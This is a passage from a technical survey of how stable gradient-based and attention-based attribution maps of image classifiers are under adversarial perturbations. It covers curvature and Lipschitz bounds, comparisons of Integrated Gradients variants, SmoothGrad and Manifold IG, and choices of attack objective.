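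The Hessian formula also fails for the original ReLU network, because H is zero inside each linear piece. When a step crosses a border and switches on hidden unit j, the gradient changes by v_j w_j, however short the step. The two-unit example approaches this behavior as β increases from 10 to 100. The slopes become 0.99995 and 0.00005, and the same perturbation moves almost all the importance from one half of the features to the other. For a ReLU network, the change in importance depends on how many borders lie within the budget and how much the gradient changes at each.

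### Curvature of the surface of equal output

Dombrowski and colleagues analyze only perturbations that leave the score unchanged. Inputs with the same score form a surface in the input space, much as points at the same altitude form a contour line on a map. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface at every point. An attack that keeps the score constant moves along the surface, so the gradient's direction can change only where the surface bends.

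They divide the gradient by its Euclidean length, n = ∇S/‖∇S‖, which preserves the ranking of the features. For two inputs p and q on the same surface, their theorem states that

$$\|n(p) - n(q)\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\; d_S(p,q) \;\le\; \beta\,C\; d_S(p,q)$$

Here d_S is the length of the shortest route from p to q along the surface. The number λ_max is the largest principal curvature in the region, which is the fastest rate at which the perpendicular direction turns as one moves along the surface. For a circle of radius r, it is 1/r. The constant C depends on the network's weights.

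The proof first bounds the Hessian. The second derivative of softplus peaks at β/4, so the Hessian can't exceed β times a constant that depends on the weights. The curvature of the surface is the Hessian, restricted to directions along the surface, divided by the length of the gradient. The theorem therefore assumes that the gradient's length is at least some positive constant c. Finally, the proof adds up the changes in the gradient's direction along the route from p to q.

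The condition on the gradient's length matters in practice because a tiny absolute change can turn a short gradient sharply. For example, if a perturbation changes the gradient from (0.001, 0) to (0.001, 0.002), its direction turns by 63 degrees. A saturated score has a gradient close to zero, so its normalised map can be very unstable.

The curvature bound is tight in the two-feature example from the previous section. The surfaces of equal output for S = ½(x₁² + x₂²) are circles, and the original input (1.00, 0.95) and the attacked input (0.95, 1.00) lie on the same circle of radius 1.38. The curvature is 0.725 and the distance along the circle is 0.071, so the bound is 0.051, which matches the actual change to three decimal places.

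On a tightly folded surface, two nearly identical images may be far apart when distance is measured along the surface, and Dombrowski and colleagues see this as one way the images can get very different maps. The other factor in the bound is β. A smaller β smooths the kinks and lowers the limit on the curvature, so they argue for computing maps on a softplus network with a small β. As β grows and softplus approaches ReLU, the bound goes to infinity, so the theorem sets no limit for the ReLU networks they attacked.

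Even for softplus networks, the constant can be very large. It is a sum with one term per layer, and each term is the product of the norms of all the weight matrices, with the norms at and below that layer squared. For ten layers with a norm of 3 each, the largest term is 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. Two unit vectors are never more than 2 apart, so a bound with a constant that large doesn't limit the effect of any perturbation an attacker would use.

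Ghorbani and colleagues sketch a related bound in an appendix, but they multiply the layers' curvatures together instead of adding one term per layer. This can't be right in general, because a single linear layer has zero curvature and would make the product zero, even though the attacker can still exploit the curvature of the other layers. Ghorbani and colleagues do call the calculation suggestive rather than conclusive.

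Mehrpanah and colleagues define curvature slightly differently, dividing by √(1 + ‖∇S‖²) instead of ‖∇S‖. This divisor is never below 1, so the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (in absolute value) always bounds the curvature, whatever the gradient's length. However, their curvature can remain small where a very short gradient turns sharply, which is where the ranking is unstable.

### Lipschitz bounds on the map

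Wang and colleagues measure the robustness of an attribution method by a Lipschitz constant λ, such that moving the input by a distance r changes the attribution map by at most λr. They derive several bounds on λ, which vary in quality.

Their first theorem states that if the model's output has Lipschitz constant L near x, then the constant λ of the simple gradient is at most proportional to L. The proof observes that no gradient in the region is longer than L, so two gradients differ by at most 2L. To get λ, it divides this by the distance between the two inputs and arrives at

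$$\lambda \le \frac{2L}{\|x - x^*\|}$$

where x* is the worst-case input. But x* can be arbitrarily close to x, so the right-hand side has no fixed limit. Softplus of a single variable is a counterexample to the theorem as stated: its output has L = 1 for every β, while the Lipschitz constant of its slope is β/4 and grows without limit. What the proof does establish is the weaker fact that the total change is at most 2L.

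A second bound follows directly from the Hessian formula. The length of Hδ is at most the length of δ times the largest absolute eigenvalue of H, so

$$\|\nabla S(x+\delta) - \nabla S(x)\|_2 \lesssim \|\delta\|_2\,\max_i|\xi_i|$$

where the ξ_i are the eigenvalues. Wang and colleagues use this as the basis for a training penalty. With a budget of ε per feature, δ can be as long as ε√d, so the same factor of √d appears as in the one-unit model. The bound is only approximate because it evaluates the Hessian at x alone, and the Hessian may be larger a short distance away.

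*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) returns to the single unit S = φ(w·x) and finds that the curvature of φ and the size of the weights control the stability of the gradient. Written out, the bound is

$$\|\nabla S(x+\delta) - \nabla S(x)\|_2 \le \sup_z|\varphi''(z)|\;\|w\|_2^2\,\|\delta\|_2$$

For IG, the distance to the baseline also matters. The analysis has the same gap as Ghorbani and colleagues' analysis, because the bound can be large even for a model whose normalised gradient map never changes.

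The Lipschitz constant λ of the raw gradient also depends on the scale of the network's class scores. Multiplying all the scores by 0.01 reduces λ by a factor of 100 but leaves the labels and the normalised maps unchanged. A small λ is therefore no evidence of a stable ranking unless it is compared with the length of the gradient. Dombrowski and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing by that length.

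#### The bound for SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad is an attribution method that averages the gradients over many copies of the input, each with its own Gaussian noise added. Wang and colleagues prove that its Lipschitz constant is at most 2F/σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and F is the largest absolute value of the output.

They first show that SmoothGrad gives the exact gradient of a different function, the original output blurred with Gaussian noise. The Hessian of the blurred function is

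$$\tilde H(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^4}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left((z-x)(z-x)^\top - \sigma^2 I\right) S(z)\right], \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(x, \sigma^2 I)$$

Since |S(z)| is at most F, each of the two terms in the brackets contributes at most Fσ², and dividing their sum by σ⁴ gives at most 2F/σ². The formula contains no derivative of S, so the result applies to ReLU networks too.

The guarantee is weak at realistic settings. If the output and pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and σ = 0.2, the noise level that Wang and colleagues used for ImageNet, the Lipschitz constant is at most 50. A perturbation of 0.01 per feature has a Euclidean length of 3.9, so the theorem only limits the change in the map to 194. But the gradient of the blurred function can't be longer than about 4, which already limits the change to about 8. The theorem improves on this only for perturbations below about a tenth of a colour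 level per feature. It also applies only to the exact average, whereas a program averages a limited number of noisy copies, 50 in Wang and colleagues' experiments. In a ReLU network, an average of 50 gradients still jumps at the borders between linear regions, though each jump is smaller.

Wang and colleagues also show that with enough noise, the upper bound for SmoothGrad is lower than the one for the simple gradient. Because this compares only upper bounds, it doesn't prove that SmoothGrad's attributions actually change less.

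### When path averaging protects Integrated Gradients

As Myana and colleagues note, a perturbation δ of the input moves the point at fraction t of IG's path by only tδ. The baseline b stays where it is and the points near it barely move. To first order, the average gradient changes by

$$\int_0^1 t\,H\big(b + t(x-b)\big)\,\delta\,dt$$

which is ½Hδ if the Hessian is the same all along the path. The factor of ½ reappears in a theorem by Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*. If the gradient of S has Lipschitz constant L, and M is the largest absolute derivative for feature i, then the IG score of feature i has a Lipschitz constant of at most M + R_i L/2, where R_i is the range of values that the feature can take. The term M comes from the multiplication by the input.

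ReLU networks don't meet the condition on the gradient, but averaging gradients along the path can still make their attributions less sensitive to perturbations. Suppose the input to a hidden unit rises by 10 between the baseline and x, stopping just short of the threshold where the unit switches on. A perturbation that adds 0.5 to the unit's input then makes the unit active over about the last 5 percent of the path. The simple gradient, taken at the end of the path, now includes the unit's full contribution, while the IG average includes only about 5 percent of it.

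The protection depends on the path cutting across the border at a steep enough angle. If the unit's input rises by only 0.1 along the path, a shift of 0.5 can change the unit's state along most of it. Wang and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with two nearby inputs on opposite sides of a ridge in the output, whose paths from the baseline differ along their whole length. A simple instance is

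$$S(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$$

with a baseline of (0, 0). For the input (1.01, 1.00), x₁ is the larger feature along the entire path, so the IG scores are (1.01, 0). For (1.00, 1.01) they are (0, 1.01). The output is 1.01 both times, but all the importance has moved to the other feature. However close together the two inputs are, the jump stays almost the same size. Lundstrom and colleagues state the general result: IG may fail to be Lipschitz when the network contains ReLU or max functions.

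Moving the baseline to (0, 0.5) removes most of the difference between the two inputs' scores. The path to (1.01, 1.00) then crosses the ridge 98 percent of the way along, giving scores of (0.02, 0.49). The path to (1.00, 1.01) never crosses it, giving scores of (0, 0.51). The simple gradient still jumps from (1, 0) to (0, 1) between the same inputs.

Integrated gradients (IG) averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the input x. In a ReLU network without bias terms, this averaging gives no protection against small input changes if the baseline is zero. Multiplying x by a positive number doesn't switch any unit on or off, so the gradient is constant along the path and IG equals the gradient at x times x. Most networks do have bias terms, and how often their paths run along boundaries where the gradient changes abruptly is an empirical question. Ghorbani and colleagues found IG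 the hardest to attack of the three methods they tested.

### Where the bounds stop

These theorems all give upper bounds on the damage an attacker could do, but a large upper bound doesn't prove that a damaging perturbation exists. Successful attacks on real networks, and constructions such as the two-unit example, prove that such perturbations exist.

A bound on the distance between two maps also does not guarantee that they rank features in the same order. If no score can change by more than r, the top-k set cannot change when the k-th and (k+1)-th scores are more than 2r apart. In an image map, these gaps are very small. If the scores of 50,176 pixels range from 0 to 0.001, neighbouring ranks are on average 0.00000002 apart.

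The variant of IG by Myana and colleagues shows how the distance between maps can shrink while the ranking remains vulnerable. At each path point, they weight feature i in proportion to exp(g_i²/τ), where g_i is its derivative and τ is a setting. They prove a bound, proportional to 1/(2τ), on the change due to shifting weights. But at any one path point, the weights have the same order as the |g_i| for every τ. Raising τ brings the scores closer together and so reduces the distance between two maps, but the features at that point can swap ranks as easily as before. They acknowledge that a large τ makes the map nearly uniform and less informative, and they choose τ by experiment because the Lipschitz constants in their theorem are generally intractable for deep networks.

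In their survey, Sarpong and Commey restate the findings of Ghorbani and colleagues and Dombrowski and colleagues in a much stronger form. They write that the two papers construct perturbations of size at most ε that change the prediction by order ε and the map by at least C, where C can be arbitrarily large. Neither paper proves such a lower bound. Ghorbani and colleagues give a first-order approximation and experiments, while Dombrowski and colleagues prove an upper bound. Sarpong and Commey state that they supply no proof of their own.

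Taken literally, the claim is false for a fixed ReLU network. The network has finitely many linear pieces, so its gradient has a maximum length and can't change by more than twice that length. Normalised maps are even more limited, since two maps with nonnegative scores that sum to one are never more than √2 apart in Euclidean distance. The change can grow without limit only if the network can be chosen freely, for instance by multiplying the max function above by a large number. The summary also covers Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from a late layer of an image network. Neither of the two papers attacked it. The survey's table of properties lists IG as continuous in the input, but the max function is a counterexample unless the network is required to be smooth.

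### A fragile network or a faulty method

The max function shows how two conflicting maps can both be correct. At (1.01, 1.00), a tiny change in x₁ changes the output, but a tiny change in x₂ does not. At (1.00, 1.01), only a tiny change in x₂ does. The simple gradient is correct at both inputs, which is why Ghorbani and colleagues conclude that the instability comes from the network and not from the attribution method.

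The same defence partly works for IG, because its maps before and after the input change both satisfy completeness and correctly describe the average gradient along their own paths. The defence is weaker for DeepLIFT, which can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function, so some of DeepLIFT's instability could come from the network's implementation.

The simple gradient correctly describes the network's behaviour very close to an input, but that may not be what the user wanted to know. Someone who asks which features matter for images like this one would want to learn that x₁ and x₂ matter about equally near the ridge, and the simple gradient doesn't show this at either point. Dombrowski and colleagues found that they could undo much of an attack by smoothing the explanation without changing the network, which suggests that the attribution method is partly responsible.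 However, the smoothed map is the gradient of a smoothed function, while the user's predictions still come from the original one. Near a ridge, a map that follows the network's exact local behaviour can't also stay stable between neighbouring inputs.

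## Attack experiments that compare attribution methods

Integrated Gradients (IG) is less fragile than the simple gradient in almost every comparison, but it is not robust. On SqueezeNet, a small image network, random noise alone replaced more than 70 percent of the pixels in IG's top 1,000. It is hard to say which method resists attacks best, because researchers have used different networks, measures and numbers of steps, and some of them tested a method with perturbations built to attack another one.

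### The original comparison

Ghorbani and colleagues randomly sampled 512 ImageNet images that a pre-trained SqueezeNet classified correctly. They attacked the simple gradient, DeepLIFT and IG separately, adapting the attack to each method but keeping the budgets and number of steps the same. As a baseline, they used random-sign perturbations, which move every pixel up or down by ε at random.

At ε = 8, the random perturbations alone reduced the average overlap between the old and new top 1,000 pixels to less than 30 percent for all three methods. Unrelated rankings would overlap by about 2 percent, so the maps kept some of their order. The noise mainly disturbed local clusters of important pixels and left the overall shape of the maps largely intact. The iterative attacks changed the maps far more than noise did, as measured by top-1,000 intersection and rank correlation. IG was the hardest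 method to attack by these two measures and by the displacement of the center of mass.

In a smaller experiment on 100 ImageNet images, the attack also worked against Deep Taylor Decomposition, which passes relevance backward through the layers and doesn't use the gradient directly.

For CIFAR-10, the team trained its own convolutional network, which reached 73 percent accuracy, and compared the top 100 pixels. IG was again the most stable method, and all the maps were more stable than on ImageNet. Part of this difference comes from the measure, because two unrelated rankings of 1,024 pixels share about 10 percent of their top 100, five times the chance level for ImageNet.

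The attacks used the same number of steps but may not have been equally strong. A search that nearly reaches the worst case for the simple gradient in 300 steps may need many more for IG, whose scores depend on 100 points along a path.

IG is also stable for a reason that has little to do with the network. It multiplies the average gradient by the difference between the image and the baseline, which an attacker can barely change. For example, if two features differ from their baselines by 10 and 1, and an attack changes their average gradients from (1, 2) to (2, 1), the IG scores go from (10, 2) to (20, 1). The feature with the larger gradient changes, but the feature with the higher IG score doesn't. Measuring how much path averaging contributes to stability therefore requires comparing IG with another method that also multiplies by the input.

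### Smoothed gradients

Wang and colleagues compared attribution methods under attack in 2020. In their attacks, they multiplied the simple gradient by the input, and did the same for two smoothed methods, SmoothGrad and their own Uniform Gradient. Uniform Gradient draws the noisy copies of the image uniformly from a small region around it instead of using Gaussian noise. IG and both smoothed methods used 50 samples each.

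The experiments used a ResNet-20 on 500 images each from CIFAR-10 and a flower dataset, and a pre-trained ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images. Wang and colleagues chose k so that the top-k set was always about 2 percent of the pixels, which removes the difference in chance levels. They tested both the top-k attack and the attack by Dombrowski and colleagues that steers a map toward a chosen target. Each attack ran for 50 steps and was repeated at budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16.

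They summarised each measure by the area under its curve as the budget doubles three times, from 2 to 16. The table shows the averages for the top-k attack on ImageNet, calculated by dividing each area by three.

| Measure | Simple gradient | IG | SmoothGrad | Uniform Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1,000 intersection (higher is more stable) | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Spearman rank correlation (higher is more stable) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
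| Cosine distance (lower is more stable) | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

IG was more stable than the simple gradient in 23 of the 24 comparisons, which cover three datasets, two attacks and four measures. Since both methods multiplied by the input, this is good evidence that path averaging helps. A smoothed method was the most stable in 18 comparisons and tied with IG in one. IG was the most stable in the other five, all on the two datasets with smaller images, and four of those five used rank correlation as the measure.

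The advantage of smoothing was clearest on ImageNet, and Wang and colleagues suggest studying how it depends on image size. But they used twice as much noise for SmoothGrad on ImageNet as on the smaller images, because the maps looked better that way. The extra noise could explain the clearer advantage just as well as image size.

On CIFAR-10, Uniform Gradient kept about 98 percent of its top 20 pixels under the top-k attack, which looks odd because its center of mass moved slightly further than that of the simple gradient. The paper's formula for top-k intersection also adds up the scores of the original top pixels instead of counting how many remain, so these values may not be comparable with those in other studies. The cosine distances don't have this problem, and they differ much less between methods on CIFAR-10, from 0.20 for IG to 0.23 for the simple gradient under the same attack.

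### Attacks that transfer from one method to another

With 50 path points, each step of an attack on IG takes about 50 times as much computation as a step against the simple gradient. If a perturbation built for the simple gradient also changes IG, an attacker can avoid most of this computation.

Wang and colleagues perturbed 200 ImageNet images to attack only the simple gradient of a ResNet-50, then computed the other attribution maps for the same perturbed images. The integrated gradients (IG) maps changed more than the SmoothGrad or Uniform Gradient maps. In one example with a budget of 4, the perturbation had a similar effect on IG and the simple gradient.

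Transfer also helps an attacker who doesn't know which attribution method the user will run. The extra computation IG requires is then a weak defence, and if a user checks a simple gradient map against an IG map, the attack may have changed both.

The result for the smoothed methods is less informative, because a perturbation that fails to transfer may be close to one that would have worked, and only a direct attack searches for it. Wang and colleagues did attack the smoothed methods directly in their main experiment. The attributions from those methods changed less than IG's on ImageNet but still changed considerably. Researchers can also use transferred perturbations to check a direct attack. If a perturbation built for the simple gradient changes IG more than the direct attack on IG does, the direct attack stopped too early.

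### Results across convolutional networks and vision transformers

The 2026 experiments by Mehrpanah and colleagues cover more methods and include vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and combine information from them through a mechanism called attention. The group trained networks on Imagenette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet), STL-10 (96-by-96-pixel images) and CIFAR-10, and attacked 500 images per configuration.

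Their measure is the distance between the maps before and after the attack, with each map scaled to length one, minus a very small penalty for changes in the output. The distance equals 2 sin(α/2), where α is the angle between the maps. It is 0 when the maps point in the same direction and 1.41 when they are at right angles. The table shows averages for networks with standard training.

| Network and dataset | Simple gradient | Gradient × input | IG | DeepLIFT | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation |
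|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Imagenette | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16, Imagenette | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| ResNet-34, STL-10 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| ViT-Tiny, STL-10 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| ViT-Tiny, CIFAR-10 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.21 |

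Integrated gradients (IG) changed less under attack than the simple gradient in all six cases. For ResNet-50, multiplying the gradient by the input produced almost all of the improvement. In the other five cases, the multiplication made almost no difference, while IG reduced the change by 43 to 69 percent. Path averaging therefore seems to be the main reason for IG's advantage, except in ResNet-50.

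DeepLIFT matched or beat IG in every row, whereas IG had been harder to attack on SqueezeNet. The two studies differ too much to settle which method is more stable. Mehrpanah and colleagues explain log-probabilities instead of pre-softmax scores, measure angles instead of rankings, and use 10 steps where Ghorbani and colleagues used 300.

The attack's ten steps may have been too few. Mehrpanah and colleagues also measured how much random perturbations changed the maps. For ResNet-50, the random perturbations changed gradient × input by 0.25 and IG by 0.20, about twice as much as the attack did. The worst perturbation must change a map at least as much as random noise of the same size does. So unless the random perturbations were larger, the attack fell well short of the worst case for these two methods, and the numbers in the table understate how fragile they are.

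Guided backpropagation's low score on ResNet-50 is also hard to interpret, because earlier tests had suggested that its maps may not depend much on the model. Wang and colleagues left the method out of their experiments for this reason. A map that ignored the model and just traced the edges in the image would be very hard to attack, but it would not explain the prediction.

Vision transformers were not consistently more or less stable than convolutional networks. On Imagenette, the simple gradient changed far less for the transformer than for ResNet-50, but on STL-10 it changed more than twice as much for the transformer as for ResNet-34. Mehrpanah and colleagues point out that STL-10 has too little training data for transformers to converge reliably.

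### Attention-based attributions

A transformer's attention weights can also serve as an explanation. In each layer, the network computes how much each patch should use information from every other patch, and a softmax turns these values into nonnegative weights that sum to one. Users can read the last layer's weights directly, average the weights over layers, or trace them layer by layer back to the image.

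Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that the stability of such maps depends on the entropy of the weights and not on the curvature of the network. For weights a₁, …, aₙ on n patches, the entropy is

$$\mathrm{Ent}(a) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i \ln a_i$$

The entropy of a layer's weights over n patches is zero when one patch has all the weight and largest, at ln n, when all patches have the same weight. If a layer can put all its weight on a single patch, an attacker could in principle move that weight to another patch, a Euclidean change of √2. If the layer's entropy can never fall far below ln n, its weights are always close to uniform and no attack can change them much. The researchers state as a proposition that the largest possible change in the weights falls as the lowest attainable entropy rises.

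The proposition concerns which weights a layer could produce, not which of them an attacker can reach with a small change to the input. A layer with low entropy can therefore be fragile, but it could still be stable if its weights change slowly with the input. The guarantee of stability at high entropy is strongest when attention is uniform, which is when the map is least useful because it doesn't single out any patch.

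The experiments on Imagenette fit the argument. With standard training, the average entropy was 5.26, just below the maximum of 5.27, and the five attention-based methods changed by between 0.03 and 0.19. Training with a much higher learning rate lowered the entropy to 5.03. It made the simple gradient more stable (its change fell from 0.11 to 0.07) but made attention rollout, which combines the weights of all the layers, less stable (its change rose from 0.12 to 0.35).

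When the researchers replaced the softmax with an attention mechanism whose weights need not sum to one, the higher learning rate did make attention maps more stable, but only with one of the activation functions they tried, GELU. Removing the softmax was not enough by itself, since with standard training the change in the last layer's weights was 0.47 without the softmax and 0.14 with it. The replacement also prevents users from reusing the weights of existing trained transformers.

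These values are not comparable with those for gradient-based methods. The attack on attention maps took 50 steps of size 0.05, while the attack on gradient-based maps took 10 steps of size 0.01. Attention weights are also all nonnegative, so two nearly uniform maps have a small angle between them even if they rank the patches in completely different orders. Gradients can be positive or negative, and two unrelated gradient maps are usually nearly perpendicular.

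### Entropy-regularised Integrated Gradients

The variant of IG by Myana and colleagues uses entropy deliberately. At each of K points on the path, the method takes the change in the output since the previous point, δS⁽ᵏ⁾, and divides it among the features with the weights introduced earlier:

$$\mathrm{ERIG}_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2/\tau)}\;\delta S^{(k)}$$

Here g_i is the derivative for feature i at point k, and the setting τ controls how evenly the features share the change. The closest existing method, IDGI (Important Direction Gradient Integration), divides δS⁽ᵏ⁾ in proportion to g_i².

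Myana and colleagues attacked IG, IDGI and their own method separately on six networks, three convolutional and three transformers. As described earlier, each attack had three starting points and 100 steps from each. No feature could change by more than 0.1, and all three methods got the same treatment, so the attack was adapted and the budgets were equal. For a map A, an input x and a perturbed input x′, the researchers computed three measures:

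- the distance between the maps, ‖A(x) − A(x′)‖;
- this distance divided by the size of the perturbation, ‖x − x′‖;
- the relative change in the map divided by the relative change in the input.

For each image, they kept the largest value from the three runs, and they reported the median over images. By these measures, entropy-regularised IG was on average about 90 times as stable as the next-best method.

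Most of this gain reflects the size of the scores, because the first two measures depend on the scale of the map and entropy-regularised maps have very small values. For example, a map that spreads a total of 1 evenly over the 150,528 values of a colour image has a length of 0.0026. IG scores can be much larger and still add up to the same total, because positive and negative scores cancel. Averaged over the six networks, the gain is close to 130 by each of the first two measures but only about 22 by the relative measure. The table shows the relative measure, where lower values mean greater stability.

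| Network | IG | IDGI | Entropy-regularised IG | Gain over the next best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 117.3 | 65.5 | 1.0 | 63 times |
| EfficientNet | 65.0 | 77.8 | 14.2 | 4.6 times |
| MobileNetV4 | 40.6 | 39.7 | 11.1 | 3.6 times |
| ViT-Base | 52.3 | 58.3 | 4.4 | 12 times |
| EVA-02 | 65.5 | 65.7 | 4.1 | 16 times |
| DeiT3 | 77.7 | 62.0 | 1.9 | 33 times |

A value of 65 means that changing the input by 1 percent of its length changes the map by 65 percent of its length. Scale strongly affects how IDGI compares with IG. IDGI appears 35 to 192 times as stable as IG by plain distance, but the two are about equally fragile on most of the networks by the relative measure.

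Some of the 3.6- to 63-fold gain may come from discarding the signs of the gradients. IG records whether a feature pushes the output up or down, so a flipped sign counts as a large change in the map, but entropy-regularised IG squares the derivatives, so a flipped sign leaves its weights unchanged. Myana and colleagues used random noise to test a version that restores the signs. On the relative measure, this version scored 41.6 on ResNet101, worse than IG's 30.3. It was only slightly better than IG on EfficientNet and MobileNetV4, but clearly better on the three transformers.

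The attack may also have been too weak against the new method. On ViT-Base it moved the entropy-regularised map only about 7 percent further than the most damaging of 50 random perturbations, but it moved the IG map almost three times as far as noise did. Perhaps no nearby input changes the new map much more, but the search may also have missed such inputs. The comparison leaves out SmoothGrad, which Myana and colleagues tested only with random noise, although smoothing had been the stronger competitor to IG in experiments by Wang and colleagues.

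Myana and colleagues tested whether the maps still describe the model by adding or removing pixels in order of their scores and recording how the model's output changed. Entropy-regularised IG came first or second on all six networks, with an average lead of 0.44 percent over the strongest alternative. Its pixel ranking at the recommended setting of τ = 3 is therefore about as faithful as those of the best existing methods. Larger values of τ made the maps less faithful.

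These checks use only the ranking of the pixels, while all three stability measures use only their scores. No measure in the attack experiment counts how many top-ranked pixels remained top-ranked, so the reported gain would not show whether features swapped ranks while their scores barely moved, the problem described earlier. A top-k attack on entropy-regularised IG, scored by top-k intersection, would be a more relevant test for someone who looks only at the most important pixels.

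### Manifold Integrated Gradients

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024), in *Manifold Integrated Gradients*, integrate gradients as IG does, but along a different path. IG's straight path from a black image to a photograph passes through darkened copies of the photograph, which may look unlike anything in the training data. Zaher and colleagues suspect that the network's gradients are irregular there and that this makes IG easier to attack.

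They use a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that learns to compress images and reconstruct them. The encoder turns an image of 110,592 values into a code of 9,216 numbers, and the decoder G turns the code back into an image. Their method connects the code of the baseline, z₀, to the code of the input, z_T, through a chain of intermediate codes. It adjusts these by gradient descent to minimise

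$$E = \frac{T}{2}\sum_{i=0}^{T-1} \|G(z_{i+1}) - G(z_i)\|^2$$

This makes the decoded images change as little as possible from one point to the next. The result approximates a geodesic, the shortest path between two points on a curved surface. If γ(t) is this path, the score of pixel j is

$$\mathrm{MIG}_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial G_j}\big(G(\gamma(t))\big)\;\frac{dG_j(\gamma(t))}{dt}\;dt$$

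With a straight path between the images, the formula reduces to ordinary IG.

The team tested the method on photographs of pets and flowers, with three standard networks. They used the attack that steers a map toward a chosen target, and measured the structural similarity between the maps before and after it. This measure compares brightness, contrast and local structure, and equals 1 for identical images. On the pet photographs, IG scored 0.36 to 0.48 depending on the network, IG averaged over noisy copies of the image scored 0.61 to 0.69, and Manifold IG scored 0.86 to 0.91. The order was the same on the flower photographs, where Manifold IG scored 0.71 to 0.86.

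However, Zaher and colleagues built all the perturbations to attack ordinary IG. The low scores for IG are direct evidence of its fragility, but the high scores for Manifold IG show only that these perturbations transferred poorly. They acknowledge that new attacks could target their method. A direct attack would have to differentiate through the encoder and the path search, which takes up to 300 rounds of gradient descent. That would take a lot of computation, but an attacker could try a shortcut, such as looking for a small change to the image that moves its code as far as possible.

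The experiment also doesn't establish that the curved path causes the improvement. The autoencoder removes fine detail, which largely makes up an attacker's perturbation, so a straight path between the two codes would also benefit. Zaher and colleagues include a straight-path method in their visual comparison, where its output looks similar to theirs on one of the images, but they leave it out of the attack results.

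Manifold IG also scored best on infidelity, which measures how badly a map predicts the change in the model's output when the input changes. On the pet photographs, it scored 1.86, compared with 7.65 for IG. But Zaher and colleagues trained their classifiers on the autoencoder's reconstructions, and the path ends at a reconstruction of the input, not the input itself. With a classifier that wasn't trained on reconstructions, the map would still explain the prediction for the reconstructed image, so a user would need to check that the classifier treats the original in the same way.

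## Experiments on the attacker's objective and the size of k

The top-k, mass-center and targeted attacks differ only in the quantity that the search increases. Researchers then choose a measure to score the result, and if they choose top-k intersection, they must also choose k. Both choices affect how fragile a map appears to be.

### Top-k and mass-center attacks on the same images

Ghorbani and colleagues ran the top-k and mass-center attacks on the same 512 ImageNet images. The two attacks lowered rank correlation and top-1,000 intersection by similar amounts. The mass-center attack moved the center of mass further, and the researchers judged that it changed the maps' appearance the most. The results on CIFAR-10, where k was 100, followed the same pattern.

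An attack should do well on the measure it maximises, so the larger displacement is no surprise. It is less obvious why the top-k attack had no clear advantage in top-k intersection. A likely reason is that the objectives are closely related. At every step, each attack follows the gradient of a weighted sum of scores,

$$\sum_j w_j\, I(x')_j$$

For the top-k attack, the weight is −1 for pixels in the original top-k set and 0 elsewhere. For the targeted attack, it is 1 inside the chosen region and 0 outside. For the mass-center attack, the weight is the pixel's position along the line from the original center to the current one, so it grows steadily from one side of the image to the other.

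The mass-center attack has to shift 20 percent of the total importance to move the center by 20 pixels, if it moves that importance 100 pixels across the image. Much of that has to come from high-scoring pixels, so the top-k intersection falls too. The top-k attack can lower the intersection without moving the center far, because its loss doesn't depend on how far importance moves. If every top pixel swapped scores with a neighbour outside the set, the top-k intersection would drop to 0, but the center would move by at most one pixel.

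Ghorbani and colleagues say that displacement of the center matched their perception of change better than the other two measures. They support this with example images, not ratings from independent viewers.

### Averages for targeted attacks

Ghorbani and colleagues gave no average for the targeted attack, since each image needs its own target region. An average over arbitrary regions would be hard to interpret, because a region covering half the image may already hold half the importance before the attack and a small one almost none.

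Averages become possible when the target is a whole map taken from another image, as in the attack by Dombrowski and colleagues. Singh, Kumari and colleagues (2019), in *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment*, shuffled 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images to assign each one a target map. They then measured how much of the original IG map survived. They had also run the top-k attack on the same networks, which allows a comparison of the two objectives:

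| Network | Top-k intersection after the top-k attack | After the targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to resist ordinary adversarial examples | 69% | 32% |
| Trained with their own method | 93% | 71% |

The targeted attack removed far more of the top pixels than the top-k attack, which was designed to remove them. Part of the difference may come from the size of the perturbation, since the original targeted attack has no fixed limit per pixel. If both attacks had the same perturbation limit, the top-k attack removed far fewer of the top pixels than was possible.

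### Lowering a sum is not the same as emptying a set

The top-k attack can fall short partly because its loss, the total score of the original top-k features, can decrease without any of them leaving the set. The search can also keep lowering the scores of features that have already left. Once a feature has dropped from rank 10 to rank 3,000, pushing it down to rank 40,000 lowers the loss further but leaves the intersection unchanged. A feature just inside the set might need only a tiny reduction to leave it, but the loss gives that feature no special weight.

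The gap also affects which input the algorithm returns. Suppose there are five features, the first two form the original top-2 set, and the search visits two inputs with these maps:

| Map | Total score of features 1 and 2 | Current top 2 | Top-2 intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.30, 0.15, 0.20, 0.18, 0.17) | 0.45 | 1 and 3 | 0.5 |
| (0.210, 0.205, 0.195, 0.195, 0.195) | 0.415 | 1 and 2 | 1 |

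The original algorithm returns the input with the lower total, which kept both features on top. An evaluator would then report that the attack achieved nothing, although the search had found an input that removed one of them from the top.

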